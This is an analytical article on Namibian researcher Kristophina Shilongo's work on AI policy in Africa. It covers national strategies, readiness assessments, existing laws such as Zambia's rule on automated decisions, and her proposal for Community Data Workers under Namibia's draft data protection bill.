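# Kristophina (Kiito) Shilongo on national AI strategies and policy readiness in Africa

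## Who Shilongo is, and the 2022 survey of AI policy in Southern Africa

Kristophina "Kiito" Shilongo is a Namibian researcher on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and of the data it depends on. She studies how African states make AI policy, including what goes into their national strategies, what they lack when they write them, and which of their existing institutions could do part of the work. Some of the push for such strategies comes from international bodies. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has given governments an ethical standard for AI and a way to measure how prepared they are. Since 2024 the African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states, has asked every member to write a strategy. Shilongo agrees that the need is urgent, but she objects to policy that puts investors before the public and to policymakers who consult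 the public late.

Shilongo has a bachelor's degree in communications from the Namibia University of Science and Technology and a master's in data and society from the London School of Economics. Before 2023 she was a research associate at Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute in Cape Town. She worked there on bringing data justice (who gains and who loses when institutions collect data about people) and climate justice into African AI policy, according to Connected by Data's *Kristophina Shilongo*. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made her a Senior Fellow in Tech Policy for 2023 and 2024.

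Her project there started with wildlife conservation. Communities in parts of Namibia, Mozambique and South Africa share in decisions about it, and Shilongo wanted to know whether the same arrangements could work for AI. The profile by Connected by Data gives two reasons for comparing AI with other sectors. Poor and historically excluded communities suffer most when data systems fail, so it makes sense to study sectors that have tried to give them a say, including those where the attempt failed. The comparison should also earn trust, because it shows that policymakers care how their rules affect people and are not just answering a demand for rules.

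In 2025 she was a Mozilla Fellow again, helping civil society groups take part in carrying out AU policy. Mozilla Foundation's *Kristophina Shilongo* also credits her with *From The Margin*, a newsletter on technology, power and justice. Namundjembo's *New study aims to reform Africa's data policies* reports that she began leading a data-governance project in five countries that June and described it as "not about copying models from elsewhere".

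Shilongo wrote much of her work with others, including the 2022 survey of Southern Africa (with nine co-authors), a 2024 study of law in twelve African countries, and a 2024 open letter to the African Union (with two organisations). She alone wrote a 2023 proposal for community representatives on data in Namibia, as well as several essays and newspaper articles.

### Strategies and readiness

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals for developing, using and governing AI. A government may use it to promise money, put a ministry in charge or announce legislation, but it is usually not law, so a citizen cannot normally sue the government for ignoring it. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) counts sixty-seven countries that wrote one between 2017 and 2023. It lists the main priorities of most of these strategies as private-sector capability,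 national competitiveness, research and education, and does not mention the protection of rights in that summary.

AI policy readiness is how far a state has the skills, infrastructure, data, laws and institutions to adopt and govern AI. Assessments of it depend a good deal on who is measuring. UNESCO launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology in Prague on 13 December 2022. It covers a country's laws and regulation, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure, and places the country on a continuum at a given moment. The resulting report, called a readiness assessment, identifies gaps, and the government then has to write its strategy. Namibia has finished its assessment and is developing a strategy, according to Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026) in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration*.

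The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, published a different framework in January 2026. CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework* lists its six factors as data availability and governance, digital infrastructure, skills, research and innovation capacity, standards, and sandboxes, which are controlled settings for experiments. Human rights and legal remedies have no separate heading. A government that built a data centre without passing its data protection bill could therefore look much readier on the ITU's factors than on UNESCO's. Shilongo considers the lack of a data protection law as serious a gap as the lack of a data centre.

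UNESCO's method is meant to help states apply its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which 193 states adopted on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation applies "on a voluntary basis" and covers eleven areas of policy, including data, gender, culture, education, labour, health and the environment. Two features are particularly relevant to Africa. UNESCO presents ethics as a basis on which societies may "accept or reject AI technologies", so refusal remains a legitimate choice. The preamble also describes low- and middle-income countries as having capacity of their own but being underrepresented in debates on AI ethics, which differs from the common view that they have nothing to contribute until they are trained.

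African Union (AU) ministers adopted the Continental AI Strategy in Accra at their session of 18 and 19 July 2024. It has five focus areas (the benefits of AI, its risks, the capabilities states need, cooperation and investment) and fifteen areas of action. The AU asks member states to write national strategies, train and keep AI specialists, and raise money domestically by declaring AI a national priority, but it cannot compel them to do so. According to the AU, the continent mainly lacks large, good datasets, high-performance computers and skilled people. The AU also asks its Commission for a five-year implementation plan that allows for the large differences in readiness between states. The strategy cites an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights in which Mauritius led the region in 2023 with a score of only 53.27, ahead of South Africa, Rwanda, Senegal and Benin.

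### The survey of nine countries

The AU's strategy did not yet exist in 2022, when UNESCO brought seven Southern African governments together at a forum. The forum produced the Windhoek Statement, a set of recommended actions on data, education and governance. That year UNESCO's Harare office also published an 89-page survey of the region, with Shilongo as the first of its ten authors.

UNESCO's *Landscape Study of AI Policies and Use in Southern Africa* (2022) reviews how the region uses and governs AI. It is meant to start a public discussion of the social, political and ethical consequences, and it also aims at "countering the narrative that the ethics of AI is still premature" as a topic for the region. UNESCO's reason is that AI is already in use in many sectors in Southern Africa. If so, the discussion is overdue, because people there already bear the risks whether or not their government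 has a policy. This applies even where a ministry has not yet connected its rural schools to the internet and could reasonably see algorithmic bias as a problem for later.

This argument shows that there is something to discuss. It is harder to say how much of a small ministry's time the discussion deserves, because that depends on how widely the systems are used, on whom, and with what consequences. A few pilot projects would be enough to refute the claim that the discussion is premature without making AI ethics a priority.

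The study has four parts. The first maps policy and regulation in Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with a further section on Africa as a whole and on the Southern African Development Community (SADC), the regional bloc. The second covers applications of AI in health and social well-being, climate change and the environment, education, and labour. The third derives ethical risks from the first two parts, and the fourth presents opportunities and recommendations. This order is sensible because it ties the risks to policies and systems that exist in the region. The four sectors closely match four of the eleven policy areas in UNESCO's Recommendation, so the survey also provides a first look at where the new standard would have to apply.

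The policy mapping fills 38 pages, compared with 15 for the applications and their risks and four for the recommendations. Two annexes explain the methodology and the search strategy behind the mapping, which is useful to anyone who wants to repeat it.

The mapping ends with a count of how often keywords occur in policies and legislation. Such counts are easy to produce and check, and they allow a rough comparison between countries whose documents differ in length and type. But they can mislead, because they measure attention to AI, and a search for AI terms may miss laws that give a country the capacity to govern it. For example, a data protection act may never contain the words "artificial intelligence" and still bind a company that trains a model on its customers' records. A national development plan can also mention AI often without committing anyone to act.

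The survey is also limited to nine of SADC's sixteen members, so "Southern Africa" in its title means something narrower than the bloc. The seven countries it leaves out include Mauritius, the leader in the Oxford Insights index. The research was done before ordinary office workers and schoolchildren had easy access to chatbots, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. The survey is still valuable as a baseline, but it is not a reliable source for a government's current policy.

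### What Shilongo says governments lack

The survey reflects the views of UNESCO and ten authors. Shilongo's own view of the gaps is in her essays and journalism, where she takes it for granted that AI has arrived and asks who set the terms.

In an article for the website Tech Policy Press, Shilongo (2023, in *Journalism*) wrote that African policies must respond to the "dependencies" that come with AI. She listed gaps in skills and infrastructure among them, alongside restrictive foreign policies on moving data across borders, both within Africa and beyond it. A readiness index gives a country a low score for lacking a data centre, while describing the gap as a dependency draws attention to the foreign supplier that sets the price and conditions when a government or firm rents computing power. More training and hardware would raise the country's score, but they would ease the dependency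 only if the country also had some control over what it bought.

Shilongo does not think AI should take priority over basic services in public spending. In the same article, she argued that African governments should not use the AI revolution as a front for failing to provide education, healthcare, welfare, safety, and financial and digital inclusion. She blames "techno-solutionism", the assumption that every social problem has a technological fix. Her position is in some tension with the AU's later request that states declare AI a national priority and mobilise domestic resources for it. The AU argues that AI will improve these same services, and in places it may, but a clinic with no nurse would get little use from a diagnostic model.

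The two pieces of advice partly overlap, though, because the African Union counts reliable electricity and broadband among the foundations of AI. A government that spent money on these first would be following both. They conflict over later spending on high-performance computing and support for AI start-ups, and Shilongo offers no cost estimates that would help a finance ministry decide.

Shilongo is also concerned about the skills of people who are not engineers. In August 2024, a joint statement she wrote with Pollicy, a feminist civic-technology group from Uganda, and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, a press-freedom organisation, pointed to "existing capacity challenges faced by African institutions and AI experts" who had to answer an AU consultation at short notice. Speaking for herself in *Data and Tech Governance for Public Interest*, she called it unrealistic to expect every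 member of a community to learn the protocols of data use and recognise when someone is abusing them. If she is right, public education campaigns will not close this part of the skills gap, and somebody will have to watch for abuse on people's behalf.

Shilongo departs furthest from the standard account in her view of data. The AU says Africa has too little of it, but her main example is a company that she thinks collects too much. In January 2023 MTC, a leading Namibian telecommunications company, announced that customers would have to pass a biometric check, such as a fingerprint or face scan, to buy its services. It had earlier justified collecting such data as protection against identity theft. Namibia had no data protection law. The country's communications regulator directed that biometrics should not be mandatory for registering a SIM card, but Shilongo writes in *Governing Data for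 Public Interest in Namibia* that MTC publicly chose to defy the directive. She accepts that a company may fight fraud, but she objects to a compulsory condition on an essential service in a small market, where a customer who refuses has almost no alternative.

Shilongo adds two economic arguments. The first is that a company with a large store of personal data can sell it to, or share it with, a bigger foreign firm, which can then undercut local competitors who have nothing comparable. No Namibian rule prevented this when she wrote. The second is that managing large stores of data costs money, which raises prices, and does not necessarily improve the product. The first argument is strong. She gives no figures for the second, and it holds better for some products than for others. A phone company gains little from keeping more face scans than it needs, while a speech-recognition system for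 a language with few recordings almost certainly improves with more of them. Her position is compatible with the AU's if one considers which data are scarce and who can access them, and she does say that communities and small businesses should have access to data for their own benefit.

On rights, Shilongo addresses the common objection that regulation scares off investment. In *Why Regulations Will Help, Not Harm, Namibia's Tech Ecosystem*, an opinion piece for the newspaper *The Namibian*, she called this a valid fear because many Namibian start-ups lack funding. She still wanted the national AI strategy, then under deliberation, to enshrine accountability and data minimisation, the rule that a business collects only the data it needs. As evidence that local firms can follow this rule, she cited Lefa, a Namibian ride service that collects only the personal information relevant to the ride.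 This single example shows that a firm can limit its data collection, but not that doing so costs little.

Shilongo also gives an example from Namibia. After the country's Supreme Court ruled in favour of recognising same-sex marriages in 2023, new profiles on the dating application Grindr jumped, and people suspected that some of the newcomers had joined to identify queer Namibians and perhaps expose them. An application could collect very little data and still be dangerous in this way. Shilongo concludes that companies and policymakers should involve the people at risk in designing products and policies, because they are likely to foresee such uses before engineers do.

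Shilongo warned that under many data protection laws and bills in Africa, a journalist who uncovers state surveillance may be committing a data breach unless the drafters include an exception. The African Union reports as progress that the number of African countries with a data protection law has more than doubled in a decade. By her account, some of those laws may threaten the rights they are meant to protect, yet they would raise a readiness score based only on whether a law exists.

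## Whether African states need new AI rules: the 2024 study of twelve countries

The 2022 survey counted how often policies and laws in Southern Africa used AI terms. For a later study, *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, Plantinga, Shilongo and four colleagues (2024) reviewed policy and legislation in twelve countries to look for law that could govern AI without mentioning it, and found a good deal. They advise governments to check what their existing rules and institutions can do before creating new ones for AI.

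Shilongo and her co-authors share the views in this study. Paul Plantinga of South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council led the work, which appeared in the journal *Data & Policy*. Plantinga and Shilongo developed the idea and the method, and Shilongo was one of five people who wrote the draft. Plantinga and two other colleagues searched the documents.

### The case against treating AI as exceptional

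Governments that believe AI will affect the whole of society, and so needs action from the top, write strategies and set up advisory councils to coordinate everyone else. Plantinga and colleagues see a risk of AI exceptionalism here, which means treating AI as so unlike earlier technology that it needs its own laws and institutions. Officials who think this way have little reason to ask what the central bank or the data protection authority already does about automated decisions. They may create a new body with the same job, which needs its own staff and budget and complicates decisions. Because few officials know the technology well, they also come to depend more on consultants and donors, and a small elite dominates the policy.

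The study's most direct evidence of exceptionalism is the language of the strategies. Mauritius described AI as able to "learn, reason and decide at levels similar to that of a human". Egypt's first strategy had a category called "AI decides, human implements", which included finding leaks in pipelines and predicting commodity prices. But a leak detector is a measuring instrument that uses statistics. An official who thinks of it as a decision-maker will want new rules to control it, but the useful questions are who installed it and who pays if it misses a leak.

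There is less evidence for the later steps. Plantinga and colleagues predict duplication and dependence and cite earlier research on technology regulation, but they do not trace a case in which a new AI body took over an existing regulator's work. A possible case came up in September 2026, when *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that Egypt's planning minister had started work on a national AI strategy with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, while the country was already carrying one out. The two efforts may complement each other, but Egyptian officials will have to make sure they do.

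Plantinga and colleagues recommend policy learning, which means using experience from other sectors, countries and earlier technologies to design new policy. They do not rule out an AI law, but they write that it is hard to say how far AI should be treated as a special case. They want governments to invest in basic digital and data governance before deciding whether AI needs separate legislation.

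### How the study worked

The researchers read policy documents, legislation and government websites, mostly from 2018 to 2023, along with influential older texts. They covered Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe because their research partners worked there. They then added Benin and Egypt so that West and North Africa would have one country each. They say the sample leans towards the south and east of the continent and towards English.

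The researchers searched for words about algorithms and automation as well as intelligence, then read the promising documents closely. They focused on strategies and who governments involve in them, human dignity and autonomy, and rules for particular sectors. They left out health, although governments often make it a priority for AI.

The researchers took their search headings from UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics, a slightly awkward choice for a study that criticises policy for fitting local conditions badly. They chose it because it is broad and gives weight to regional diversity, human rights and the rule of law. They concede that prescribing values to states can seem at odds with policy that citizens build from below. But they used the Recommendation mainly to sort material, and revised the headings as they read. A unit of South Africa's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research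 also had a central role in developing the Recommendation, so it is not entirely foreign.

### Rules that already cover automated systems

Some of the most mature law that the team found deals with electronic transactions. Governments passed it to make emails and digital signatures legally valid. Botswana's 2014 act recognises contracts that an automated system forms with a person or another automated system. It also holds senders responsible for messages from systems they programmed, unless someone can prove that the system did not execute its programming properly.

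Under this rule, a shop whose chatbot promises a customer a refund cannot simply blame the software. But the exception suits programs that follow fixed instructions. A language model that invents a refund policy has not clearly failed to execute its programming, because it works by producing plausible text. A court would have to decide whether the exception applies.

Rwanda's 2021 data protection law comes closer to addressing current AI. It defines profiling as the use of personal data to evaluate someone, including by predicting their performance at work, economic situation, health, behaviour or movements. This definition covers much of what employers and lenders now buy AI systems to do.

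Banks offer a different sort of precedent. They have long used statistical models for tasks such as estimating how many borrowers will default, and after the 2008 financial crisis, international guidelines pushed them to manage the risk that a model is wrong. A bank typically keeps a list of its models, has people other than the developers test them, and compares predictions with results. Plantinga and colleagues describe this as an established capability in many African banks and think other sectors could learn from it, though they note that banking is heavily regulated. A district hospital has no comparable team to test its models and no regulator that will require one.

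South Africa's code of practice on air dispersion modelling is perhaps the most surprising find. These models estimate how pollution will spread from a source such as a factory. The code sets out which models are acceptable and requires enough information for the authorities to make a proper decision. Under the wider rules on environmental impact assessment, people with a stake in the project can learn about the method and object to the findings. South Africa therefore already had public scrutiny of a model, though it didn't call this AI governance. The analogy is limited because air models rest on known physics, while the reasoning of a large neural network is much harder to inspect, and its supplier may replace it a few months after the authorities have approved it.

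### A refused loan in Zambia

Zambia's right to human intervention is the clearest test of how well an existing law can protect people. Suppose a market trader in Lusaka applies for a loan on her phone. The lender's software checks her mobile-money records and rejects her application within seconds, without any employee seeing it.

Section 62 of Zambia's *Data Protection Act, 2021* prohibits subjecting a person to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly affects" them. A refused loan probably qualifies. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA) uses an online loan refusal as its example when explaining a similar rule in Zimbabwe.

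The lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for entering into a contract, if another law authorises it, or if the trader has explicitly consented. Most lenders would try to use one of these exceptions, probably by pointing to a box she ticked. Even then, the lender must provide safeguards, including a chance to explain her side to a human and contest the refusal. She can also ask for the "basic logic" of the automated processing and have errors in her data corrected, which would help if the lender had confused her records with someone else's. If the lender ignores her, she can complain to the Data Protection Commissioner, appeal to the High Court within thirty days of the Commissioner's decision, and ask a court for compensation if she has suffered damage.

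This is quite a lot of protection from a law written without modern AI in mind, but it has several gaps. The trader has no right to the loan. She may learn the basic logic of the system and still not know why it refused her in particular. Section 62 sets no standard for the person who reviews her case, so the reviewer could read the same score and repeat the refusal. Because of the word "solely", a lender that has an employee click "confirm" on every recommendation could argue that the section does not apply. A public lender may also be able to rely on an exemption for official tasks and work in the public interest.

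The trader also sees only her own case. If the software refuses nearly all women who sell at markets, she cannot tell from her file, and section 62 does not require the lender to check for such a pattern.

Companies may also disagree about who made the decision. In South Africa, the credit bureaus' code of conduct says that members "do not provide decisions or even the basis for a decision on credit". If a Zambian bureau took the same position, the lender could blame the trader's score while the bureau denied having decided anything.

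### Whether the existing rules work

The study shows that such rules exist but cannot show that they work, because the researchers excluded court decisions and did not examine whether anyone had carried out the policies. They acknowledge these limits, and some of their examples are discouraging. For instance, they could not tell whether Rwanda had implemented any of the recommendations in its four-year-old policy on protecting children online.

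In March 2026, government representatives and experts from twelve African countries met in Nairobi. According to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, they reported that data protection law is enforced unevenly, regulators have little technical capacity to assess AI, ministries coordinate poorly, skilled people tend to leave, and there is too little money to maintain systems after the pilot phase.

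The OECD nevertheless reaches much the same conclusion as Plantinga and colleagues. It advises policymakers to look for relevant provisions in existing data protection, consumer and sector laws before drafting new ones. It adds that where capacity is limited, better enforcement may achieve more than a new institution. This is reasonable, because a new AI authority would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the data protection office, and might well hire away its staff. Both regulators would be understaffed, but the existing one already has a legal mandate and some experience.

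The case for dedicated rules is stronger where existing law does not apply. Plantinga and colleagues acknowledge that the usual data protection rule covers only personal data, and only decisions. A system that forecasts harvests from satellite images may use no personal data, yet a bad forecast could leave a government short of food. According to Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026), the Global Index on Responsible AI found that no legal framework covers 79.5% of its governance indicators in Africa. How far this contradicts the 2024 study depends on how far the index counts general laws like Zambia's, but older statutes seem unlikely to fill a gap of that size.

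### Borrowing from Europe

The wording of Zambia's section 62 closely follows Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Rwanda's definition of profiling is nearly identical to the European one. Plantinga and colleagues mention that the GDPR's influence on African data protection law is well documented. Some of what they count as existing African capability therefore came from EU law only a few years earlier.

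Zambia did adapt the text. The European rule covers decisions that "significantly" affect a person, and Zambia dropped the adverb, which makes its rule broader. But Zambian judges do not have to follow EU court rulings on what the original means. In one such ruling, in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. That ruling would be very useful to the trader in Lusaka if her lender and the credit bureau were blaming each other.

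African governments now face the same choice over the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act classes credit-scoring software as high-risk and requires developers to manage risks, check their data and document how the system works. A law like this would fill a gap for the trader, because someone would have to examine the software before lenders used it to refuse anyone credit. Governments would struggle to find people to do this and to make foreign developers cooperate. The OECD also favours stricter rules for riskier uses, but accepts that countries may take different routes. It describes countries' leverage over systems built abroad as limited, and suggests taxing revenue earned locally and setting conditions for entering the market.

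The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that importing AI tools is not enough and that countries must adapt them to local languages, institutions and data. Imported laws need adapting too. It would be sensible to start with the European list of high-risk uses, cut it to what the regulator can inspect, and give the inspections to bodies that already know the sector.

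### What governments have done since

Governments have continued to write AI strategies. The OECD listed seventeen African countries that had adopted one as of April 2026, less than a third of the African Union's members. The number is approximate because Lesotho appears both as an adopter and as still drafting, and Zimbabwe appears twice, for 2023 and 2026. AlgeriaTech, a trade site, cites a company report from the same month that counted sixteen and described Nigeria, Morocco and Namibia as moving towards legislation.

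Part of the disagreement is over what to count. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, treats national strategies and policies as "soft law", meaning guidance without legal force. It found fifteen such documents, twelve strategies and three policies, according to *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape*, The Point's reprint of the analysis. Adoption has clearly grown. In *African countries are racing to create AI strategies*, written soon after the AU published its own strategy in 2024, the Global Center on AI Governance put the number at "at least eight" and asked whether countries were putting the cart before the horse. More will follow, including Gabon, which was finalising a strategy for 2026 to 2030 in November, as Whitehead reported in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (2026).

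In *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, Shehu and Onunwa (2025) tried to measure what governments do with their policy documents, since counting the documents reveals little about this. They scored twenty countries on twelve criteria, for a maximum of 24 points. The criteria cover policy design, capacity to implement the policy, governance and accountability, and engagement with other countries and foreign investors. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest with 20 points each, followed by Kenya and Mauritius with 19. More than half of the countries had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, a law or a monitoring system to it. Shehu and Onunwa also report that 35 African countries have data protection laws, but few have regulators with the technical capacity to audit an algorithm.

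The scores help show what is missing, but there is some reason to doubt the ranking. None of the four top-ranked countries had a general, binding AI law. Foreign engagement accounts for three of the twelve criteria and legal frameworks for only one, so a country can score very well by attracting data centres and hosting conferences. Some of the evidence is also weak. Ethiopia gets credit for public participation in drafting the policy it adopted in June 2024, but the two workshops the authors name took place afterwards, in July 2024 and July 2025. Funding is more informative than the ranking. Ethiopia gave its AI institute about $7.7 million in 2025, and Kenya committed about $1.1 billion to carry out its strategy by 2030.

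South Africa illustrates the difference between having a strategy and being able to govern AI. It is missing from the World Bank's map of economies with a national strategy because it withdrew its AI policy in April 2026, according to Whitehead's *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (2026). Yet it supplied many of the 2024 study's best examples, including the air-quality code, industry codes on personal data, and a legal right to written reasons for administrative decisions. In November, President Cyril Ramaphosa promised an AI action plan within 90 days, according to Whitehead's *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days* (2026). That leaves little time to review existing law, but officials could use the study's footnotes as a starting point.

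Zimbabwe has gone further with its strategy, and its experience shows a weakness in the advice to build on existing institutions. In March 2026, President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched a strategy for 2026 to 2030. Its flagship projects are a national AI competition, a regulatory sandbox for AI products, an innovation fund, a central data platform and a literacy campaign, according to *Zim AI strategy* (Tendai, 2026). The government drew on UNESCO's readiness method and held national consultations. It wants to use AI in sectors such as farming, health and mining, keep control of the country's data, and base the technology on Ubuntu, a philosophy that understands people through their relationships with others.

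The strategy also proposes an AI-powered "National Reality Check Platform" to verify media and government communications. MISA's *Implications of Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy on Freedom of Expression* (2026) objects that the government has not specified who would run it, by what criteria, or with what safeguards. Existing law makes this worse, because Zimbabwe already criminalises "false data messages", an offence the authorities have used against journalists, and its cyber-monitoring centre sits in the president's office without judicial oversight. Policy learning would have to include learning which laws to repeal. MISA also points out that the strategy's promises about rights need legislation to support them, while officials could build the surveillance systems without it.

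In November 2026 Zimbabwe's cabinet approved an AI charter with ethical rules, oversight and a complaints process. The information minister said it introduces binding commitments, according to Telecompaper's *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI*. The government then told every ministry and agency to appoint an AI liaison officer and write an implementation plan, as Whitehead reported in *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer* (2026). Plantinga and colleagues would probably approve of giving the work to ministries that already know their sectors. But a cabinet charter cannot repeal the offence of sending false messages, because that would take an act of parliament.

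## Namibia: the proposal for Community Data Workers and the government's AI plans

Zambia and Zimbabwe have data protection laws that citizens can at least try to use, but in June 2023 Namibia had only a draft. That month, Shilongo published an essay for Mozilla on what the draft lacked. She proposed that the law create Community Data Workers, local representatives who would help people understand and contest how companies and public bodies use their data.

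Part of her case rests on Namibia's small population. India and the United Kingdom struggle to regulate data because their systems are so complex, and she thinks a growing economy of about 2.5 million people could avoid some of this. She has a point, since a regulator in Windhoek has fewer banks and phone companies to oversee than one in Delhi. But a small country also has fewer taxpayers to fund the regulator and fewer specialists to staff it. Namibians (about three million of them, by the 2023 census) are also spread over an area more than three times the size of the United Kingdom, which makes local representatives expensive to train and supervise.

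### A village under the draft bill

The Ministry of Information and Communication Technology's *Draft Data Protection Bill* (2022, though dated 2021 in its title) would create a regulator called the Supervisory Authority and impose duties on data controllers, the people or bodies that decide why and how personal data are processed. Shilongo credits the draft with protecting privacy, but objects that offenders would pay a fine to the Authority while the people and communities they harmed would have no legal recourse. She also asks how the Authority would make people aware that such harm is not inevitable, especially when companies profit from it.

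Suppose a company surveys the households of a village in northern Namibia for a cattle vaccination programme. It records each family's herd, phone number and debts. A year later it sells the records to a lender, whose software marks the village as a bad risk. When drought comes, the lender refuses loans to families who need to buy feed, and some of them lose their cattle.

Under the draft, the company must collect data for a specific purpose, tell the families that purpose, and assess any new use against it. Selling vaccination records to a lender would probably fail this test unless the families had agreed. A villager could ask the lender, free of charge, whether it held data about her. She could then request a copy, possibly for a fee, and have wrong or unlawfully obtained records corrected or deleted.

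She could also complain to the Authority, which would have to help her put the complaint in writing if she needed help. The Authority could summon witnesses as the High Court does, apply for a warrant to search the company's offices, or try to arrange a settlement. If the company had processed the data unlawfully, it would owe the Authority a fine, and the family that lost its cattle would receive none of it. Later regulations would set the amount.

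Shilongo's claim that harmed people have no legal recourse is therefore a little too strong. The villager could file a complaint and might get a settlement, possibly including money. But if the company refused to settle, the bill would give her no right to compensation.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a Namibian think tank, had made the same criticism seven months earlier in *Not fit for purpose* (2022), compiled by the South African firm ALT Advisory. The paper accepts that other Namibian law might allow a claim for damages, but IPPR still wanted the bill to provide for one expressly, as South Africa's law does. Suing a company on general legal principles is slow and expensive, so a family that has just lost its herd is unlikely to try.

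An earlier draft would have served the villagers better. In IPPR's *Data Protection in the Age of Mass Surveillance*, the journalist Frederico Links describes how it had a whole part on the rights of data subjects, which the ministry later removed. That part included rights to compensation and representation, and a right not to be subject to automated decisions. IPPR wrote in its 2022 submission that it could find no clear reason for the removal.

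The later draft also keeps a reference to the old text. It defines automated decision-making and permits it only under "Section 11", but its own section 11 deals with the conduct of the Authority's board members. In the contents list of what appears to be the earlier draft, held in the legal database CYRILLA, section 11 is the right concerning automated decisions. The lender's software would therefore have faced a rule something like Zambia's under the earlier draft, but the later draft refers to a section that no longer contains that rule. The Authority could still cover automated decisions by issuing a code of conduct for lenders.

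The village is in a weaker position than any single family because the draft defines a data subject as an identifiable living individual and gives the village no rights. A man who was away during the survey gave the company no data, yet the lender may turn him down because of where he lives. He can ask for the data in his own loan file, but a risk rating for an entire village is not obviously personal data. Shilongo's concern for communities as well as individuals makes most sense in a case like this.

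### What a Community Data Worker would add

Shilongo takes the idea from researcher J. Nathan Matias, who compares "community technology workers" to the community health workers found in many countries. She also suggests building on forms of collective governance such as data trusts, in which trustees manage data on other people's behalf. Her Community Data Worker would represent the community's interests, seek redress for damage (including damage caused by AI developers), and help the Supervisory Authority monitor companies from the data subject's side.

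In the village, the worker would first help by noticing the pattern. Like the market trader in Lusaka, each family knows only that the lender refused its own application. A worker who heard the same story from a dozen families would have reason to suspect that the lender was rating the village, and might connect this with the vaccination survey. The families would not need to know anything about data protection for the worker to notice this, which matters to Shilongo because she doubts that everyone can learn to recognise misuse.

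The worker would then need information from the lender. In 2022 Namibia's National Assembly passed an access to information law that compels public and private institutions to release information in the public interest or to protect people's rights. The law provides for an Information Commissioner, and Shilongo wants the data protection law to connect the Commissioner's mandate with the Supervisory Authority's. She does not describe the procedure, but the worker could plausibly ask the lender how it rates villages, take any refusal to the Commissioner, pass any findings to the Authority, and report back to the families.

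IPPR had asked for a similar link in 2022, for a more administrative reason. Both regulators might have to handle a person's request for records about herself, so IPPR wanted the two laws to set out how the regulators' mandates would fit together. Shilongo's proposal adds a person in the village who would use the link.

Part of her scheme would work without a new office. The draft lets any person complain, so a teacher or a church group could complain on the families' behalf. However, the Authority may drop a complaint if the person who made it lacks "a sufficient personal interest" in the matter. It could drop a complaint from a worker who had never applied for a loan, so the law would need to expressly permit workers to act for the community.

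The larger difficulty is that a representative cannot win compensation that the law does not provide. Shilongo wants the workers to seek "recourse for damages", so Parliament would have to create a right to damages as well as the post. Restoring the deleted rights to compensation and representation would achieve a good part of what she wants, probably at much lower cost, but the families would still have to discover the problem themselves.

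### How far conservancies are a model

Shilongo argues that Namibia already has a precedent in wildlife conservation. A conservancy is an area in which a community manages and benefits from wildlife through an elected committee, under the Nature Conservation Amendment Act of 1996. She says the committees make sure members share in the benefits, tell them about their rights and how to seek redress, and advocate for them. She values the arrangement because people trust it and because it recognises that historical injustice affects how communities deal with the system.

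Shilongo cites no evidence of how the committees perform, such as a survey of members or a record of disputes that a committee took up and won. An elected committee can still favour its chairman's relatives, or listen mainly to the men who own the most cattle. The precedent is good evidence that Namibian law can give a community a representative body. To show that such bodies represent their poorer members well, she would need to know who attends the meetings, who receives the money, and what happens to people who complain.

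Data differ from wildlife in ways that would make the Community Data Worker's job harder, even if every committee worked perfectly. The 1996 Act gives a conservancy rights over game in a defined area, and the community can earn money from tourism and hunting, so a safari operator has to negotiate with the committee. The worker would have no comparable rights over the village's data, which the company already holds and can copy freely. Villagers also cannot see a risk score the way they can see an elephant in their crops.

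The community is also hard to define. A conservancy has boundaries and members, while one Namibian may belong to a village, a phone company's customers, a clinic's patients and the speakers of a language. Shilongo concedes that it is not "clear-cut" how to define data communities or form them so that each could have a worker. She notes that India faces similar questions in trying to govern non-personal data.

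The queer Namibians on Grindr in Shilongo's own example share a serious risk from misuse of their data, but they live all over the country and may be hiding their sexuality from their neighbours. They might be especially unwilling to confide in a representative chosen by their village. They would need a worker attached to an organisation they trusted, wherever it was based. Most Namibians do not live in a conservancy, so even a successful rural scheme would miss much of the population.

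The comparison with health workers fits some of these cases better, because a health worker can be useful without controlling a resource, by recognising a problem and sending the patient to a clinic. But this depends on having a clinic, and Namibia currently has no Supervisory Authority for a Community Data Worker to send people to.

### Who would pay and appoint the workers

The essay does not say who would pay the workers or choose them. Under the Ministry of Information and Communication Technology's draft, the Authority might pay them, since it could engage people to provide services and fund itself from parliament, fees and levies on data controllers. A levy on banks and phone companies could pay for the workers without taking money from schools or clinics, which Shilongo would presumably welcome. However, the Authority does not exist yet, and one worker for each of the country's more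 than eighty conservancies would be a large payroll for it.

If the Authority paid the workers, it would probably want to appoint them, and they might hesitate to criticise it or the government. Under the 2020 draft, parliament would have appointed the Authority's five board members from ten candidates the minister nominated. Under the later draft, the minister appoints them and sets their pay with the finance minister's agreement. IPPR objected that this made the Authority much less independent. The minister needs a reason to remove a member, such as misconduct or neglect of duty, and must first give the member a hearing. But a worker whose village complained about a ministry would still rely on a regulator whose board another minister had chosen.

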